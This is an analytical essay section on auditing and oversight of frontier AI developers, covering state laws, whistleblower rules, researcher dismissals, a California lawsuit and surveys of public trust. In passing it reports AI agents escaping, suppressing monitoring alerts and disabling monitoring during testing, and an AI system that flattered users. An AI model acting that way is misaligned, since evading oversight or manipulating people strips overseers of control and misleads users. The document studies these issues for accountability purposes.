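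Developers may have difficulty finding auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack experience with formal audits or the independence the act requires. The firm advises developers to start looking now.

### Measures that don't require an audit

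On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider an organisation's technical expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from control by the company it assesses. The organisations can charge market rates but can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending them, for example over misleading audit reports.

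No AI company has to hire one of the listed organisations. But if someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an earlier audit that followed the standards is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. That could encourage companies to seek audits, but also to choose the most lenient organisation on the list. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator McNerney's office, calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework. On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, which, according to CIO Dive, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Together the two laws could help supply the auditors that Illinois will need.

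The federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so it imposes no duties. Illinois lets a company comply with a designated federal law instead of the state's, but only if the federal law requires equivalent independent audits. But a federal law that overrode state law altogether could end the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit took place.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is already in effect but voluntary, and a company that ignored it would face no penalty under the accord itself. Signing it may have had some influence, since OpenAI presented its pilot with four assessors as meeting its obligations under the accord. As evidence of safety, a signature is similar to the voluntary commitments of 2023.

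### Employees as a source of evidence

Embedded assessors mostly work from records and staff that the company makes available. Other employees can know things that those sources leave out, and can tell a regulator which records to ask for. They are especially useful for checking whether the company's evidence is complete, because the company doesn't choose what they notice.

If 20 employees know about a serious problem and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it to someone outside the company, the chance that at least one reports it is about 64%. If fear of dismissal cuts each employee's chance to 1%, that figure falls to about 18%. The drop could be larger in practice, because seeing a colleague fired tends to discourage many employees at once.

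An employee's report can be wrong, because employees see only part of a company and some have grievances. A report is therefore most useful when someone can check it, which is a reason to send it to a body that can demand records. Apollo's restriction on publishing what OpenAI's staff say also wouldn't apply to an employee who went directly to the attorney general.

Under SB 53, a company can't retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause for their belief. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made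 the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. A director or officer accused in a report doesn't get to see it.

The rules of proof favour employees. An employee who sues must show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can award legal fees and order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

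The protection covers only reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside assessors such as METR. An ordinary engineer who notices a disabled monitor may not be a covered employee and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law mainly protects reports of legal violations, so it may not cover reports of a dangerous but legal practice. Illinois has copied most of SB 53's protections but not its special rules of proof. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

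### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quotes the company as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think.

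Balesni says he was told he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that his work involved several companies' commitments to keep their models monitorable, and that the researchers say in their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that the three also deny being the source of an article in The Information about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model.

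OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said an investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The company said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it has never fired anyone for raising them. It declined to go into detail because it generally keeps employment matters private.

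Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. The two accounts could both be partly true, since a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against someone it finds troublesome. Outsiders could judge better with the messages to METR, the written policy, the investigation's findings and evidence of how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rule. If one of the researchers sued under SB 53 and showed that an internal warning about catastrophic risk had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to produce strong evidence for its version.

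The dismissals may discourage other staff from talking to assessors, even if OpenAI was entirely justified. Because the company hasn't explained what the three did wrong, employees can't be sure what they are forbidden to tell assessors, and the safest course is to say less. A written rule on what staff may tell an assessor, agreed with the assessor and published, would reduce this uncertainty without OpenAI having to discuss anyone's personnel file. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far. METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November, although with a narrower scope than it had proposed.

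### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled the public about this. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations.

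Part of the case concerns OpenAI's public assurances. Bonta's office says OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped while telling the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight. The office also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

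Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he describes. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is also seeking $2,500 for each violation. Eighty violations would cost OpenAI only $200,000, but the total could be far larger if the court counted each user who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. An order to install particular monitoring systems would probably matter more than the penalties, especially if someone had to report to the court on OpenAI's compliance.

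A lawsuit can bring out evidence that a company wouldn't volunteer. Each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The state could ask for the messages that on-call staff exchanged after the June alert, or for drafts of OpenAI's public statements that show what the company knew when it made them. The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas before the suit with "just a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to do so.

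The public may not see much of this evidence. Judges can seal trade secrets, and a settlement could end the case before a trial. Litigation is also slow. By the time a court ruled on the monitoring OpenAI had in place in July 2026, the company would have replaced the models and monitors it was using then.

Lawsuits can make companies less candid as well. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Other companies may decide it is safer not to publish such findings. A legal duty to disclose reduces this problem because companies then also take a risk by staying silent. Courts and prosecutors could also be more lenient when a company promptly reports a problem than when someone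 else exposes it.

### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic's statements also became subject to US securities law when it went public in November 2026. Investors who buy shares in a US public offering can sue if the offering document contains a false statement of an important fact, or omits one that the company had to include. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, though for later statements they generally have to show intent or recklessness. The chief executive and chief financial officer must also personally certify the company's regular financial reports.

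These rules could make some false claims about internal models much more expensive for companies. If a company told investors that its monitors covered every internal agent, and its market value fell by $10 billion when a breach showed otherwise, investors could try to recover much of that loss. The three state laws, by contrast, do not count a fall in share value as damage. A public company must also disclose a serious cybersecurity incident, which would probably include a major theft of model weights, within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

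Securities law does less to discourage silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the main anti-fraud rule prohibits half-truths but not pure omissions. A company may therefore break that rule if it praises its monitoring without mentioning a month-long failure, but not if it says nothing about its monitoring. Public companies have another reason to be vague, because courts tend to dismiss claims over statements such as "we are committed to safety" on the ground that no reasonable investor would rely on them.

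Facts that matter for safety don't always matter to investors. A 1% chance that an internal model sabotages its successor might greatly worry a regulator without affecting this year's profits. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the markets, pays people 10% to 30% of the money collected when their tips lead to penalties above $1 million. An engineer who knows that a claim to investors is false could therefore have a financial reason to report it, whether or not SB 53 covers the engineer's job.

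### When only the regulator knows

The summaries of risk from internal use are exempt from public-records laws in all three states. California also allows only staff with a specific need to know to see them, and SB 53 doesn't list them among the reports that officials may pass to the legislature or the federal government. New York's office can share them with other government bodies.

This secrecy keeps details of weak safeguards from attackers, and it will probably lead companies to write more frankly than they would if competitors and journalists could read the summaries. An official who receives summaries from several companies can also notice when one never mentions a problem that all the others report.

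The public can benefit from this only through what the regulator does. Suppose half of the companies have adequate controls, and a regulator who reads every summary closely would take public action against 60% of the inadequate companies and, by mistake, 5% of the adequate ones. If this regulator takes no action against a company, the chance that its controls are adequate rises from 50% to about 70%. If the regulator reads only one summary in five, the lack of action raises the chance to just 53%, about as much as the company's own assurance did in the earlier example. People who don't know how many of the summaries the regulator reads can't tell which figure applies.

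California's first annual report on AI incidents is due in January 2027, followed by New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The reports will give anonymised totals, so readers will learn that incidents happened but not which companies to trust less.

Regulators could tell the public more without revealing secrets. They could name the companies that filed on time and report how many summaries officials read in full. They could also report how often officials asked for the underlying assessment and whether they received it. SB 53 doesn't expressly give California's emergency office the power to demand that assessment. The New York office can consider additional reporting requirements when it makes rules, so it could ask for more than a summary without a new law.

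## Whether checked evidence changes public trust

If regulators published more about what AI companies report to them, most people might keep their existing opinions. Companies often assume otherwise. *Building trust in AI*, an article about Anthropic's approach to transparency, asserts that publishing information about safety practices "builds and maintains public trust", but offers no evidence for this. Checking companies' evidence could also make public trust more accurate without increasing it.

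### What people say they want

Americans have little confidence in AI companies. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 59% had "not too much" confidence or none in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in a survey of 3,007 adults the year before (Gallup, 2025). Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%. However, distrust is mostly confined to rich English-speaking countries, according to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), and trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rose in nearly every market the firm tracks.

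People also say they want outside checks. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey in which 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) asked what would make people more willing to trust an AI system. The study covered more than 48,000 people, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). In the survey reported in Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully, and 55% said this would increase their trust in AI models.

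| Survey | Sample and date | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | Confidence in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" | 8% a great deal or quite a bit; 25% some; 59% not too much or none |
| Gallup | US adults, 2026 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% a lot or some |
| Vigers and Lall | Nationally representative sample of US adults | Who should test AI systems for safety before release | 72% independent experts |
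| University of Melbourne and KPMG | People in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | "I would be more willing to trust an AI system" if "it is assured by an independent third party" | 74% agree |
| Just Capital | 1,000 US adults online, not a random sample, 18 August 2026 | Whether a slowdown for more careful evaluation would increase trust in AI models | 55% yes |

None of these questions is about internal models. Gallup's covers any business that uses AI, and Just Capital's combines evaluation with a slowdown. Pew and Just Capital also ran their surveys before METR began working inside Anthropic in October, so their results can't show whether embedded assessors have affected public trust.

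The 74% figure is hard to interpret because respondents could agree without giving anything up. The University of Melbourne and KPMG asked about eight safeguards, and between 74% and 86% of people said each would make them more willing to trust a system. Independent assurance ranked lowest, below safeguards such as a right to keep one's data out of the system (86%) and clear accountability when something goes wrong (82%).

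Surveys that force people to choose give a better idea of how much they care. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal than putting innovation first. Putting governments in charge instead of companies added only about 3 points, and Brazilians slightly preferred companies. This suggests that people care much more about what the rules are for than about who enforces them, though the survey didn't include independent assessors as an option and measured which rules people prefer rather than whom they trust.

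### Experiments with certificates

Researchers can test whether a check changes people's judgement by showing its result to a random half of participants and comparing the two groups. Several teams have done this with certificates for imaginary AI products. Their results apply to audits of AI companies only by analogy, because a company is harder to judge than a product and already has a reputation.

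*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results, from three experiments. In the largest, 846 people, mostly in the UK, read about an AI system that either screened job applications or recommended music. Some also saw a label for trustworthy AI and read that a panel of experts had checked the system. The label raised their trust in the system's competence by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. In an earlier experiment with 232 people recruited through social media and direct messages, a label that listed the principles behind it raised this kind of trust by 2.6 points.

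The 0.8 figure may overstate the benefit of a certification label. In the largest experiment, the researchers told everyone that some AI systems had earned a label, and told the comparison group that the system in question "has not received a certification label". Part of the gap could be a penalty for lacking the label. People rarely get such a notice about an AI company that has refused an audit.

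Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found no clear gain in trust when an AI financial adviser was described as certified or formally proven. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it to hand to an adviser. One group had a human adviser, and another had an AI system with no quality checks mentioned. The other two had an AI system certified by TÜV, a German body known for inspecting cars, or one formally proven, in the mathematical sense, to work correctly. Average trust was 3.16 out of 5 for the AI with no checks mentioned, 3.06 for the certified one and 3.04 for the proven one, and these differences were too small to distinguish from chance. People handed the proven AI about €4,300 more on average than the one with no checks mentioned, but this difference could also have been due to chance.

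The two studies may disagree partly because their certificates were worded differently. Tausch and colleagues told people that TÜV's certificate covered the adviser's processes and did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. De Almeida and colleagues' label came with no comparable warning. If that is the reason, the caveats that an honest assessor should attach to a conclusion may make it much less reassuring. Neither study tested this explanation by adding and removing the caveat in the same experiment, and the studies also differed in product, country and sample.

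*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally had no effect, but raised trust among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood these least, so they could read too much into a narrow check. Tausch and colleagues describe an old example from online shopping, in which a seal covering a website's business and security practices led customers to expect better products.

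Neither de Almeida and colleagues nor Tausch and colleagues varied whether the system deserved its certificate, so their results can't show whether certificates make trust more accurate. If any label adds 0.8 points, a company benefits as much from a lenient certifier's label as from a strict one's. A better experiment would have people choose among several systems, some good and some bad, and measure how often they picked the safer one with and without real assessments of those systems.

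### Relying on intermediaries

Few people will read an assessment themselves. *Building trust in AI* acknowledges that standard model cards (technical summaries of a model) often fail to tell non-specialists what they need to know. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 83% of people weren't aware of any law or policy on AI in their own country, so few are likely to know the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Most people will depend on journalists, academics and officials to tell them what an assessment found and whether to believe it.

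Many of these intermediaries are not widely trusted themselves. Gallup (2026) found in June that 38% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in higher education. The figures were 17% for newspapers, 14% for television news and 9% for Congress, compared with 20% for large technology companies. Pew Research Center found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Views of the regulator also depend on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier pattern.

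A listener who suspects an assessor of favoring the company should discount a pass more than a fail. In the earlier example, passing a check raised a listener's belief that a company is adequate from 50% to 83%. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the assessor is biased and would pass the company regardless of what it found. A pass then raises the belief to only 62%. A fail still lowers it to 6%, the same as before, because a biased assessor wouldn't have failed the company. If the listener instead suspects the assessor of hostility to AI companies, they should discount a fail and take a pass at face value.

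When one assessor passes a company and another fails it, the fail should count for more if adequate companies rarely fail. If the assessors' errors are independent, a listener's belief that the company is adequate should drop from 50% to about 23%. In practice, people can believe whichever assessor they already liked. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), an experiment on misinformation, offers an analogy. It found that people's prior trust in news organisations affected how well warnings on false content worked when the warnings came from the platform, other users or fact-checkers, but not when they were attributed to AI.

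No intermediary is obviously acceptable to everyone. When Just Capital asked who should monitor AI safety, 23% of respondents chose a federal agency like the one that approves medicines, 18% chose an industry coalition, 13% chose an international board of experts, and 20% weren't sure. (Just Capital attributes the 23% to daily users of AI, but its other comparisons suggest that the figures describe all respondents.) The 72% who want "independent experts" to test AI may have different experts in mind, and support could fall once people learn who the experts are and who funds them.

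Some intermediaries act on evidence instead of explaining it. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) points out that audits help buyers and investors check what a company tells them. Insurers have an even more direct interest in being right. If a company wants $100 million of cover against a breach with a 3% chance of happening each year, the insurer must charge at least $3 million a year to break even. If an audit convinces the insurer that the chance is 1%, it can charge $1 million. People who can't judge the audit could learn something from the premium if the insurer publishes it. But the insurer's losses are capped at $100 million, so people could learn little from the premium about the risk of a catastrophe costing far more.

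### When accurate evidence lowers trust

Honest checks can't raise trust on average if listeners start with accurate beliefs. Suppose half of all companies are adequate and listeners know this. The check will pass 57.5% of companies and fail 42.5%. Listeners' belief that a company is adequate rises to 83% if it passes and falls to 6% if it fails, which still averages 50%. Checks raise average trust only if listeners were too sceptical beforehand. In this example, listeners who started at 30% would end up at about 40% on average, and those who started at 70% would fall to about 58%.

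A check that lowers trust in a company with a real problem is working as intended. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that flattered its users. A label disclosing the flattery lowered people's trust in the system's morals by 0.18 standard deviations, which is a small effect. If you picked at random one person who saw the label and one who didn't, the one who saw it would be less trusting about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the label did nothing.

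The label did much less to protect people from the flattery, since the system's advice influenced them almost as much as before. People outside the laboratory can also rely on AI without trusting the companies behind it. Pew Research Center found that 49% of Americans use AI chatbots, although most have little confidence in the companies that make them. A company could therefore lose public trust over a bad audit but keep most of its customers.

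Accurate information can also lower trust by more than it should. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which half of a representative British sample saw an article labelled as AI-generated, while the other half saw the same article without the label. People who saw the label thought the article was less accurate. Similarly, readers might trust a company that published 50 minor incidents less than a competitor that had 500 and published none.

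This gives companies a reason not to volunteer for checks. Suppose a company cares only about how much people believe in it, and silence would leave that belief at 50%. If passing a check would raise belief to 83% and failing would lower it to 6%, the check is worth the risk only if the company thinks it has more than about a 58% chance of passing. The companies that most doubt their own controls are therefore the least likely to volunteer, even though outsiders would most like to examine them. Even a careful company may hesitate after METR reported that Anthropic had understated how fast its research was accelerating.

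Competition could still push companies to accept checks. De Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen a certified system trusted an uncertified one less, so a company that refused checks might lose trust once its rivals had accepted them. But that pressure works only if people know which companies have refused, whereas a legal duty to accept checks would work even if they didn't.

### Conduct, accountability and shared benefits

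A sceptic could say that people respond to how companies behave, whether anyone can hold them to account and who gains from AI, rather than to evidence. The financial adviser experiment supports this view. After people had decided how much to invest, Tausch and colleagues told half of them that the adviser had earned 10% a year and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher among those told of a gain, which is a very large effect. The researchers detected no effect from certificates or proofs.

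In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's statistical model, people who expected more benefits from AI trusted it more, but trust was more closely related to whether people thought current safeguards were adequate and had confidence in the organisations that use AI. These are correlations, and the last is nearly circular, because people who have confidence in those organisations will naturally tend to trust AI. An audit of a training pipeline also won't reassure someone whose main worry is jobs, and Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years.

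The sceptic is probably right about what changes people's trust, but results are a poor guide to the safety of internal models. Tausch and colleagues told participants that the market had contributed to the adviser's gains and losses, and people still gave the adviser much of the credit or blame. Judging AI companies by results would be even less reliable because disasters are rare. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. Their chances of going three years without an accident are 97% and 86%. Three years without an accident should therefore raise a listener's belief that a company is careful from 50% to only 53%, about as much as the company's own assurance would. People who rely on visible results will find out which companies are careless mainly through accidents.

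Judging a company by its conduct, or holding it accountable, requires knowing what it did, and most of the relevant conduct happens where the public can't see it. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would help regulators hold companies to the law, and that a good audit could help clear a wrongly blamed company. People wouldn't have to read the audit to benefit from either. If an assessor's finding led a regulator to fine a company or a customer to cancel a contract, the public would see the kind of consequence that sceptics say it responds to.
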